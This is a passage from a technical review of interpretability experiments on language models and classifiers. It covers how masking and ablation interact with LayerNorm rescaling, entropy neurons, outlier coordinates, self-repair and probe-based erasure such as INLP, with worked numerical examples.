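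The layer 12 results of the GPT-2 sweep are at least consistent with rescaling. For all six neuron masks, confidence on the auxiliary classes held up better than accuracy, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, while at layers 9 to 11 it always held up worse. Scaling up the remaining scores would have this effect, but so would a mask that lowers the target class's score on every text, because the target class would then compete less with the correct class on texts from the other classes.

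### What the readout uses

The formula is the same whichever layer set the value of x(j). A clean effect at the last layer therefore shows which coordinates the readout uses, but not where in the model the classification happened.

The position of the mask relative to the final normalisation also matters. If the mask comes after it, the change is simply

s′(k) − s(k) = −(sum of U(j, k) y(j) over the masked coordinates)

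where U(j, k) is the readout weight without the gain. The other coordinates keep their values, so there is no rescaling. Zero also has a different meaning there. A coordinate zeroed before normalisation generally reaches the readout as some other number, because LayerNorm still subtracts the mean and adds the offset.

Haider and colleagues' algorithm masks a layer's output and then continues the run, which would put the mask before the final normalisation. A replication should check this in the code, because the widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2 normalises the last layer's stored vector before returning it. If the ranges came from those stored vectors and the mask acted on the vectors before normalisation, the ranges would not match the values being masked. Running the masked vector through the readout a second time, with λ fixed at its unmasked value, can separate direct loss from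 rescaling.

### Confidence can change while the prediction stays the same

Suppose three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and something multiplies all three scores by the same positive factor t. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Factor t | Class A (%) | Class B (%) | Class C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 84.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 23.1 | 14.0 |
| 0.2 | 45.1 | 30.2 | 24.7 |

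Class A always has the highest score, because multiplying the scores by a positive number t preserves their order. The odds between any two classes are raised to the power t. Confidence in the correct class can therefore fall from 84 to 45 per cent without any wrong answers or loss of information about the class.

Some units in language models work in much this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied hidden units in the last feed-forward block that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Oddly, these units have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another.

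The explanation lies in the readout. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed GPT-2's readout matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the scores, and found that roughly the last dozen have almost no effect. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. They lengthen the vector but leave the components that affect the scores almost unchanged, so λ grows and normalisation shrinks all the scores together.

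To test this, they set a unit to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, then did the same with λ frozen. For 100 randomly chosen units, freezing λ made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. (Anyone reading both papers should know that Stolfo and colleagues use "direct effect" for the change with λ frozen, while Baroni and colleagues use it for a change that includes the rescaling.)

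One of these units, in layer 12 of GPT-2, seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Keeping the unit's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the output's entropy by up to 70 per cent when a text repeated itself and the next token was easy to predict.

Baroni and colleagues confirmed the role of normalisation by testing a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm. Fixing any of three confidence units at its average value raised the loss in the original model but not in this version. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. They suspect that this overconfidence is only partly due to the confidence units no longer working.

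*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons changes whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training, more so than ablating any of 100 random sets of units. Ablation evidently can change some predictions, because these neurons have a small but nonzero influence on individual scores. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training (the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant), so they could not explain why the two differ in confidence. A GPT-2 fine-tuned as a classifier has probably kept its entropy neurons too, though nobody seems to have checked.

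Stolfo and colleagues also found units that affect confidence differently, by raising or lowering each token's score according to how common the token is, which can change which token scores highest. GPT-2 masked at layer 2 seems to answer with the most common emotion whatever the text, which could be a similar effect, but when masked at layer 7 it seems to default to the rarest emotion. A simple shift towards the most common label therefore does not explain both results.

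A mask at layer 5, for example, changes the inputs to the confidence units in layer 12. A layer profile may therefore show a drop in confidence at a layer where the mask removed no class information. One check is to find the single factor t that best restores the masked model's confidence across all texts. Any drop that remains after applying t must have another cause.

BERT's result on DBPedia-14 would pass this check. With half the neurons at the penultimate layer off, the correct class's lead over an average rival shrank to about a sixth of its original size. If this were only a rescaling, the same factor would also have lowered confidence on the auxiliary classes to about 20 per cent. That confidence stayed at 97.2 per cent, so the mask must have removed something specific to the target class.

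### Class values separate with depth

Haider and colleagues plotted the values of six neurons at every layer of GPT-2 on AG-News. In early layers, the curves for the four news categories largely overlap. They begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart in later layers.

This explains why range masking cannot be selective early in the model, where the target class's range also contains most of the other classes' values. But the explanation is based on plots of a few neurons per layer, without published measurements of the overlap at each depth.

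The curves begin to separate at layers 5 and 6, but selectivity in the sweep does not clearly rise until layer 10. The two results come from different datasets, and emotions may separate later than news topics. Or the emotion classes may already separate by layer 6, but the mask does so much general damage there that the separation makes no difference. Measuring the overlap on Emotions at each layer would distinguish these cases.

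A layer can also encode the class when the curves for each class overlap in every individual neuron, because the differences may be spread over many neurons. The plots therefore show when the class becomes visible in individual neurons, which may be several layers after the model has computed it.

There is some independent evidence that middle layers convert information about words into something more abstract. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built word sequences that follow the same pattern in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream, and at about the same depth the word the model had just seen became harder to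 identify.

Their ablations are consistent with this. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing attention heads that mainly combine information from several sources lowered reasoning accuracy the most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing heads that mainly pass information along lowered it the least. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads are concentrated in the middle layers. If classification works similarly, a mask in the middle of GPT-2 interrupts an unfinished conversion, which would hurt every class. But the tasks were symbolic and mathematical reasoning, so applying these results to emotion labels is a guess.

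### Early errors pass through more layers

After a mask at layer 3, nine more layers work from a damaged vector. For a small error δ(ℓ) after layer ℓ, the error in GPT-2's final vector is approximately

δ(12) ≈ [I + J(12)] × … × [I + J(ℓ+1)] × δ(ℓ)

where I is the identity matrix and J(k) describes how layer k's contribution responds to a small change in its input. If each of nine layers made the error 10 per cent longer, it would more than double. If each made it 10 per cent shorter, it would shrink to 39 per cent. Depth therefore gives an error more opportunities to grow, but does not guarantee that it grows, and later layers can also offset part of the damage. The approximation itself breaks down for large errors, and zeroing a fifth of the coordinates is a large one.

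The number of remaining layers can't fully explain the sweep results. Layer 1 has the most layers after it, yet masking there did the least damage to the target class. Attention can recover some of the lost information from the other tokens, but it can also do this after a mask at layer 2, where the target drop is about six times as large. Something in the stream, or in the set of neurons the ranking selects, seems to change abruptly between layers 1 and 2.

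One way to trace the damage is to remove a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and leave the rest of the run unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this method to find which layers depend on which. In GPT-2, it could show whether the damage from layer 2 reaches the answer mainly through layer 3 or builds up gradually across later layers.

### A few very large coordinates

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the stream have values far larger than the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Kovaleva and colleagues as one of the two papers that discovered these coordinates, and credit it with showing that removing them sharply lowers performance. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described a similar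 phenomenon in larger language models, which they called "massive activations". Single coordinates in these models can reach values in the thousands, according to the literature review in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026).

GPT-2 is an extreme case among the smaller models. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned it on five two-class tasks, with four random seeds each, and found only eight different outlier coordinates across all the runs. The three largest were the same coordinates as before fine-tuning. The variance of the largest averaged about 3,500, a standard deviation of about 59. The largest variance in BERT was about 5.

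Ranking by mean activation is likely to put such coordinates at the top for every class, and zeroing even a few of them would have disproportionately large side effects. If 767 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the remaining one has a value of 59, zeroing that one multiplies the others by about 2.4 at the next normalisation.

At layer 12, if the readout gives the large coordinate about the same weight for every class, the mask makes the model more confident and changes few labels. At layer 3, the same mask sends distorted inputs through the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of nine more layers. Because those blocks are nonlinear, their output is not just a scaled version of the usual one. The classifier could then fail on every class at once, as GPT-2 does in layers 2 to 7. This would explain why masks chosen by the same rule are destructive in early layers and mostly harmless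 to other classes at the end.

Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on the sweep, and the related evidence is mixed. Large coordinates can appear suddenly, which supports the explanation. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw the length of the first token's vector jump from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. However, other tokens' vectors were roughly a tenth as long, and the sweep's mask acts on the last token. Figures for the largest activations anywhere in a text may therefore exaggerate what the mask removes.

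Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the few "rogue" coordinates that dominate the cosine similarity between vectors did not dominate the model's behaviour. In layer 12 of GPT-2, similarity computed without the top three coordinates explains only 23 per cent of the variance in the full measure. To test the effect on behaviour, they zeroed one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted distribution over words changed.

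That experiment doesn't settle the matter for the early layers, though. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and offset to zero, so the mask acted after the division by λ. The large value still counted towards λ, and the other coordinates kept their usual scale. The experiment therefore excluded the rescaling through which masking a large coordinate could damage all classes, and it did not cover layers 2 to 7.

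Large coordinates can also carry information about the class. Rudman and colleagues tried to replace the whole fine-tuned model with one threshold on its largest outlier coordinate, chosen using 500 training examples. In GPT-2 this worked remarkably well:

| Two-class task | GPT-2, full model (%) | GPT-2, one coordinate (%) | BERT, full model (%) | BERT, one coordinate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
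| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of five tasks | 81.9 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 69.4 |

A mask that included this coordinate would then remove class information along with the general scale. But a model doesn't necessarily depend on a coordinate that is enough to classify a text. Haider and colleagues report only moderate drops on SST2 and IMDB, which they attribute to redundancy, although masks that favour large values should have included such a coordinate if their model had one. A single threshold also can't separate six emotions, so the two-class results may not carry over to the sweep.

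Rerunning the sweep with a modified mask would test this hypothesis. At each layer, the ranking would exclude the coordinates of the last token whose variance is at least five times the average, and the next neurons in line would replace them so that the mask still covers 20 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, the auxiliary drop in layers 2 to 7 should shrink considerably, and masking only the excluded coordinates should reproduce much of the original drop. If the drop stays about the same, the hypothesis is wrong.

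A third run, with the original mask but with every later λ fixed at its unmasked value, would show whether the harm comes from rescaling or from losing the coordinates' content. An even quicker check is possible on AG-News. Haider and colleagues name 481 and 447 as the neurons with the highest activation in one of their GPT-2 plots, and checking whether these are outliers in the same model would take minutes.

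### A late unit that commits to an earlier answer

A small Sudoku model shows that working out an answer and committing to it can happen far apart in the network. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions. Each token places one digit in one of the 81 cells, so there are 729 possible placements. The model completes 97.5 per cent of new puzzles correctly.

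They focused on cells where the rules allow only one digit. Just before the last feed-forward block, they applied the final readout to the residual stream and compared the scores of the nine digits for each cell. The correct digit already scored highest in 98.77 per cent of more than a million cases, usually by a wide margin.

The last feed-forward block then determines which cell to fill. It contains 91 hidden units, each of which responds when one particular cell has only one possible digit left, and together they cover all 81 cells. Each unit raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount, which gives the cell a larger share of the total probability without changing how its digits rank. These units work differently from an entropy neuron, which scales all the scores in the vocabulary together.

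Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the units on 1,000 boards with two such cells. For the cell that the model was about to fill, they replaced the activation of the corresponding unit or units with its average. The correct placement's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the correct placement in the other cell rose by only 0.66. The correct digit already ranked first before the block ran, although this ablation alone would suggest that the model solves the cell in the last layer.

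In the same model, an intervention in the middle layers need not disrupt all of the model's behaviour. Using probes, Kniazev and Fijalkow found directions in the stream that encode whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. These directions emerge at layer 4 and stay nearly the same through layer 7. On 300 boards, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed three of these directions so that the stream encoded the digit as already present in the target cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, this change lowered the correct placement's score by about 25, more than twice the effect of removing the late unit, and almost always changed the model's choice. In 73 per cent of cases, however, the new choice was still a legal move on the original board.

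The Sudoku result comes from one small model trained on one kind of puzzle, and its directions are probably much tidier than those for emotions in GPT-2. Still, it suggests that the general damage in GPT-2's middle layers may be due as much to the mask as to the depth. Changing three well-chosen directions left the Sudoku model's play largely coherent, whereas the GPT-2 mask deletes 154 coordinates because their values are large.

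## How later layers offset an ablation

Later layers can make up for part of what a mask removes, an effect researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2, two layers follow layer 10 and none follow layer 12. In the sweep on Emotions, neuron masking lowered accuracy on the target class by 43.0 points at layer 10 and by 57.1 points at layer 12. Self-repair may have reduced the drop at layer 10, so the smaller drop doesn't show that layer 10 matters less. Nobody has measured self-repair in that sweep, but experiments on other models show how large it can be and where it comes from.

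### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated some attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found that other heads took over part of the task. They suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

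One study measured the importance of each attention layer and feed-forward block in two ways. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score after replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt and letting the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be larger because removing an important component should also disrupt later layers.

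To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of all the later ones. In their examples, a later attention layer added much more to the answer's score than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so the drop measured after an ablation there would be less than a third of the layer's direct effect.

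At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward blocks, whereas attention contributed more after early ablations.

### Noisy repair with several causes

Replacing a whole layer's output is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

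self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In models of several families and sizes, later components on average partly compensated for the ablation of many late-layer heads. The amount of compensation varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes later components more than made up for the missing head, and the model did better without it. For other heads, the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in score after ablation.

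One of the two causes Rushing and Nanda identified is the final normalisation, which scales up what remains when an ablation shrinks the vector. Their rough estimate is that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. A small rescaling is enough because it applies to the correct token's whole score, so a 2 per cent increase adds 0.3 to a score of 15. Zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been contributing to it. They therefore advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

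The other cause is that some components partly cancel earlier ones. Suppose one component adds x to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, that counts as 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has started doing what the removed one did. A few hidden units in the last feed-forward block often did much of this cancelling. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 of these units per layer, the most important one offset at least 10 per cent of a head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The units differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely.

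Layers often cancel each other in this way in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the second layer's contribution partly opposed the first's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they varied the strength of the first contribution, the opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the first contribution, the next layer tended to add something in the same direction, most strongly in early layers. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain any offsetting in the GPT-2 sweep.

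### A true/false task with a few decisive units

If later components normally counteract a signal, self-repair may be little more than their ceasing to do so once the signal is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this idea by varying the signal gradually instead of deleting it.

The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average score of the correct answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true" for a true statement) minus the average score of the wrong answer's tokens.

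In each model, one or two hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, called the core, have a very large influence on the verdict. Giving these units the values they have on the partner statement, while leaving the text unchanged, reduced the margin, summed over both statements, by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries roughly half of the total effect. This overstates the core's share, because the swap reverses its signal instead of removing it. Swapping every unit in the model would reverse the entire margin, a fall of 200 per cent. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, removing the core's signal would reduce the margin by about 26 to 28 per cent, which is still remarkable for one or two hidden units.

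### The dose formula

Let a be a core unit's value on the statement in question and a′ its value on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the unit's value with v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value.

Suppose a unit has the value 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, the midpoint m is 2.5 and the difference Δ is 1 − 4 = −3. Setting the unit to 2.5 gives a dose of 0, so the unit no longer pushes the classification towards true or false. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of 2 × 2.5 / (−3), or about −1.67. Because 0 lies beyond the false statement's value of 1, the unit now pushes the classification towards "false" more strongly than its value on the false statement would.

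For the false statement, Δ is +3 and the same zero gives a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the original signal. Zero ablation therefore removes the unit's ability to distinguish the statements, since both now produce the same value, and also pushes both verdicts towards "false". Accuracy would fall on true statements and might improve on false ones. Such a push is one way a masked classifier could end up giving every text the same label, as GPT-2 seems to do when masked at layer 2 or 7.

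Mean ablation is not always safe either. If a unit averages 2.5 over all statements but has the values 4 and 3.5 on one pair, mean ablation gives the first statement a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement value comes from a true or a false statement.

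The sign of the dose also matters for class masks. The invented neuron used earlier to compare replacement rules has a mean of 2.0 on the target class and 3.5 on a second class. With these means in place of a and a′, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of about +3.7. This would make a text look more like the target class, the opposite of what the mask is for. Range masking doesn't avoid the problem, because it would set the neuron to 0 on most target texts and leave it near 3.5 on most others, moving the classes further apart at this neuron.

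### Contributions that change in a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to the dose. A unit's contribution E is the part of the margin that disappears when they give that unit its value from the partner statement. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict, and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

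where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and the slope γ is the strength of the unit's link to the core. They fit one slope per unit but allow "own" to differ between true and false statements. If γ is negative, the unit works against the core, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it reinforces the core.

One hidden unit in Mistral's last layer shows how this can look like repair. On true statements, "own" and γ are both about −0.40, so in an ordinary run the unit contributes about −0.80, against the correct verdict. It contributes about −0.40 at a dose of 0 and almost nothing at −1, the swap. The contribution rises by 0.80 only because the unit stops opposing a signal that is no longer there, but someone who ran only the swap might conclude that the unit was compensating for the loss.

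They chose the later units from the models' weights before running any doses, looking for units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". Most were hidden units, and the rest were parts of attention heads. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero:

| Model | Core units | Fall in margin after the swap (%) | Later units tested | Opposing | Reinforcing | Held-out R² |
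|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 52.7 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 53.9 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 54.9 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 56.6 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 7 | | 81 | 52 | 16 | |

Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of 52 to 16 comes from units chosen for their vocabulary, so it is weak evidence of how common opposition is in the rest of the model.

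For the last column, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it by running the models at 0.5 and −0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the new results that the lines predicted. The typical error was about 9 per cent of a unit's range.

Those new doses lie between the old ones, however, so any smooth curve would fit them fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The response is therefore slightly curved, though the law is a good approximation. Below a dose of −1, most units' contributions level off and the law breaks down for them; only ten of the 68 stayed on their lines. Zero ablation in the worked example has a dose of −1.67, which is outside the range where the law holds reliably.

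Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must name the correct one of two people. They varied the signal from two heads known to supply the name and measured ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The strongest was a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing whatever word the model is about to predict.

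### What the dose account explains

This account explains why the late feed-forward blocks in Chinchilla lowered the top answer's score less after an ablation, and it fits the regularity of the response at layer 23. It also explains some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. They replaced a head's output with its output on random text, so the dose would have varied between replacements, and a unit with a steep slope would have responded very differently each time.

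Backup components are a harder case. A head with an "own" term of +0.3 and a slope of −0.3, for example, would contribute nothing in an ordinary run and 0.3 once the signal is gone. It would fit the law perfectly, but "taking over" and "ceasing to oppose" would describe it about equally well. The straight-line relationship is evidence against a switch that comes on only when the signal drops below some level. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such switches may exist elsewhere, in units with no link to the core in ordinary runs.

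Normalisation is a separate cause of the offset. In three of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent counteracting component and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in its contribution. But they swapped values, which doesn't necessarily shrink the vector, and they note that deletion usually does. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the estimate of 30 per cent for ablated heads.

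The evidence comes mainly from one task with two possible answers, where the answer is read at a single token. With six emotions, there is no single partner value, and each later unit may respond to a different combination of classes. In addition, the core consists of hidden units, whereas Haider and colleagues masked coordinates of the residual stream.

### Redundancy without repair

A small drop can also occur when no later layer changes its behaviour. If two layers supply the same information, the model needs only one of them.

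*Deneb-Vritra*, the study of swapped names, gives a likely example. The model chose the answer option with the misplaced name on 66.9 per cent of 320 questions. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 (counted from 0) reduced this to 16.2 per cent, a fall of 50.7 points, compared with a fall of 41.2 points for the best single layer. Accuracy with the original names barely changed. The name tokens stay in place throughout, so the next layer can still attend to them after attention is blocked in one layer.

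A second experiment in the study supports this. The researchers replaced the vectors that hold the model's assessment of each option with those from a run with correct names. Replacing them before layer 13 restored less than 5 per cent of the correct option's lead, presumably because later layers read the misplaced names again. Replacing them after layer 16 restored 70 to 90 per cent.

The window's advantage over the best single layer is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the layers' separate effects may simply add up. Layers 16 and 17 separately account for at least 46.2 of the window's 50.7 points, with layer 17 contributing at least five. The evidence would be stronger if the window had a much larger effect than the sum of its layers' separate effects.

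### Telling the cases apart

Three invented cases show which measurements distinguish repair from redundancy. Layer A comes before layer B, and the numbers are how much each layer adds to the correct class's lead over the other classes.

| Case | A adds | B adds | B adds after A is removed | Drop in lead, A removed | Same, with B held fixed | Drop in lead, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
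| Redundancy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Counterweight | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When two layers are redundant, removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so accuracy stays the same and only confidence falls. Removing both eliminates the lead. Removing both also reveals a backup but not a counterweight, because the opposition disappears along with the signal it opposed. Detecting a counterweight requires holding the later layer fixed while removing the earlier one.

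The later layers' contributions are easy to hold fixed in a masking experiment. If the mask changes the vector after layer ℓ by δ, adding δ to the unmasked model's final vector gives the result with those contributions unchanged. Comparing this result with the ordinary masked run shows whether the later layers reduced the damage or added to it. Masking in layers 2 to 7 of GPT-2 harms every class, and the later layers may well have added to that damage.

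Masking windows of adjacent layers as well as single layers, as suggested earlier, takes little compute. GPT-2 has nine possible windows of four layers, so six target classes require 54 masked runs. The mask has to act after every layer in a window, because otherwise the next layer could write the class signal back into the zeroed coordinates.

The report should also give the dose. For a class mask, it is reasonable to set a to a neuron's mean on the target class and a′ to its mean on the auxiliary classes. The median dose over the masked neurons, and the shares above 1 and below −1, would show how often the mask strengthens the target's signal or overshoots in the other direction. Neurons with nearly equal class means should be counted separately, because dividing by a tiny Δ gives them very large doses even though they carry little information about the class.

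## Testing whether the model needs what the layer holds

If masking a vector at some layer ruins a classifier's predictions, those predictions depended on the vector in some way. This doesn't show that the model needs the class information stored at that layer, because a mask can do a great deal of damage without removing that information. A small drop in performance is no easier to interpret, since later components can adjust to an ablation and hide part of its effect, as Ahmad and colleagues found. A researcher therefore also has to check whether the intervention removed the class information.

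### A label written twice

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang explains the problem with a vector of only two coordinates. Suppose a layer stores a two-valued label y twice, so that

h = (y, y)

and a probe trained on this layer happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors can read y from the second coordinate without any loss. If the later layers use the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses. If they use the second, nothing changes. The label is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without it.

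The check is to train a new probe after the ablation. Jiang did this for small models trained on three tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of rearrangements. In Dyck, it reports how many brackets are open at each point in a string, from 0 to 10. The models were transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and two versions of Mamba, a design that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. All had four layers and 128 coordinates, and Jiang used four random seeds for each combination of task and model.

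To ablate the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, one subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

In one transformer trained on Dyck, a probe at the first layer scored 100 per cent before this ablation, and a new probe scored 100 per cent after it. In a Mamba model trained on Parity, the figures at the last layer were 98.7 and 98.8 per cent. In 58 of the 60 trained models, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1). Yet the same ablation reduced the models' task accuracy on Dyck by close to a third. These models evidently depended on that particular direction, but the ablation had not removed the information.

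### Removing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, continues where the single ablation stops:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the layer's vectors.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
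5. Delete all the collected directions at that layer while the model runs, and measure the drop.
6. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

The last step matters because deleting many directions is harmful whatever they contain. Removing k random directions from a vector with d coordinates removes k/d of its squared length on average. In a layer with 128 coordinates, removing 32 directions therefore removes an average of a quarter of the squared length, and removing 100 removes more than three quarters.

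These are the results for the four-layer transformers. The drops are relative (shares of the accuracy above chance), and the layer numbers start at 0:

| Task | Layer | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards (%) | Chance (%) | Drop, INLP directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0 | 32 | not given | 9.1 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Dyck | 0 | 100 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
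| Parity | 3 | about 96 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| S3 | 3 | about 96 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Jiang concludes that the models do rely on the information, even where ablating one direction had suggested otherwise. On Parity and S3, the single-direction drops were at most 4.9 per cent according to the main text. (An appendix gives 32.3 per cent for the Parity transformer, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.)

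The Parity and S3 results are weaker evidence than they look. Layer 3 is the last of the four, so little more than the readout comes after it. The readout is normally a linear classifier, so if no linear probe can recover the label, the readout can hardly do so either, and a large drop was almost guaranteed. The Dyck result at 32 directions is more informative, because three more layers follow and could have computed the depth from whatever remained. Even there, the random directions match the INLP directions in number but not necessarily in how much of the vector's variation they carry. Jiang compared directions with similar variance only one at a time, and removing a random one caused a drop of at most 0.4 per cent.

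### Where the erasure falls short

In larger models the procedure often reaches its limit on directions before the probe falls to chance. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two small pretrained language models with 768 coordinates per layer, and removed up to 256 directions. Only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance. On Parity, Pythia still lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance, compared with 0.02 when random directions were removed. On Dyck it lost 0.92, but removing random directions also lowered its accuracy above chance by 0.42.

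The results also vary widely between seeds. The figure of 0.71 has a standard deviation of 0.35. In the small Mamba models on Parity, the average drop was 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one of those seeds, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought the probe to 51.4 per cent, barely above chance, but the model's performance on the task did not drop at all.

INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, which may explain that case. The model might have kept the label in a nonlinear form, and the final normalisation, which is nonlinear, could have made it readable again. Or the readout may have used a faint signal that the probe missed. Nobody has a general method for removing nonlinear information. According to *Refit the Probe*, a 2022 attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues blocked one type of nonlinear probe but not another.

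### Where a probe reads best and where ablation hurts most

It is tempting to assume that the layer where a probe reads the label best is also the layer where damage costs the most. Jiang tested this by ablating the probe's direction at every layer of three fine-tuned models. These are the Dyck results, with relative drops in per cent, standard deviations over four seeds, and layers counted from 0:

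| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

The two peaks differ in all three models, but only Mamba's difference is convincing. With four seeds, the standard error of a mean is half the standard deviation. If the layers are treated as independent, the gap between the two drops is about 1.2 standard errors for Pythia-160M, 1.5 for Pythia-410M and 4.6 for Mamba. Picking the largest of 12 or 24 noisy drops also tends to exaggerate its size.

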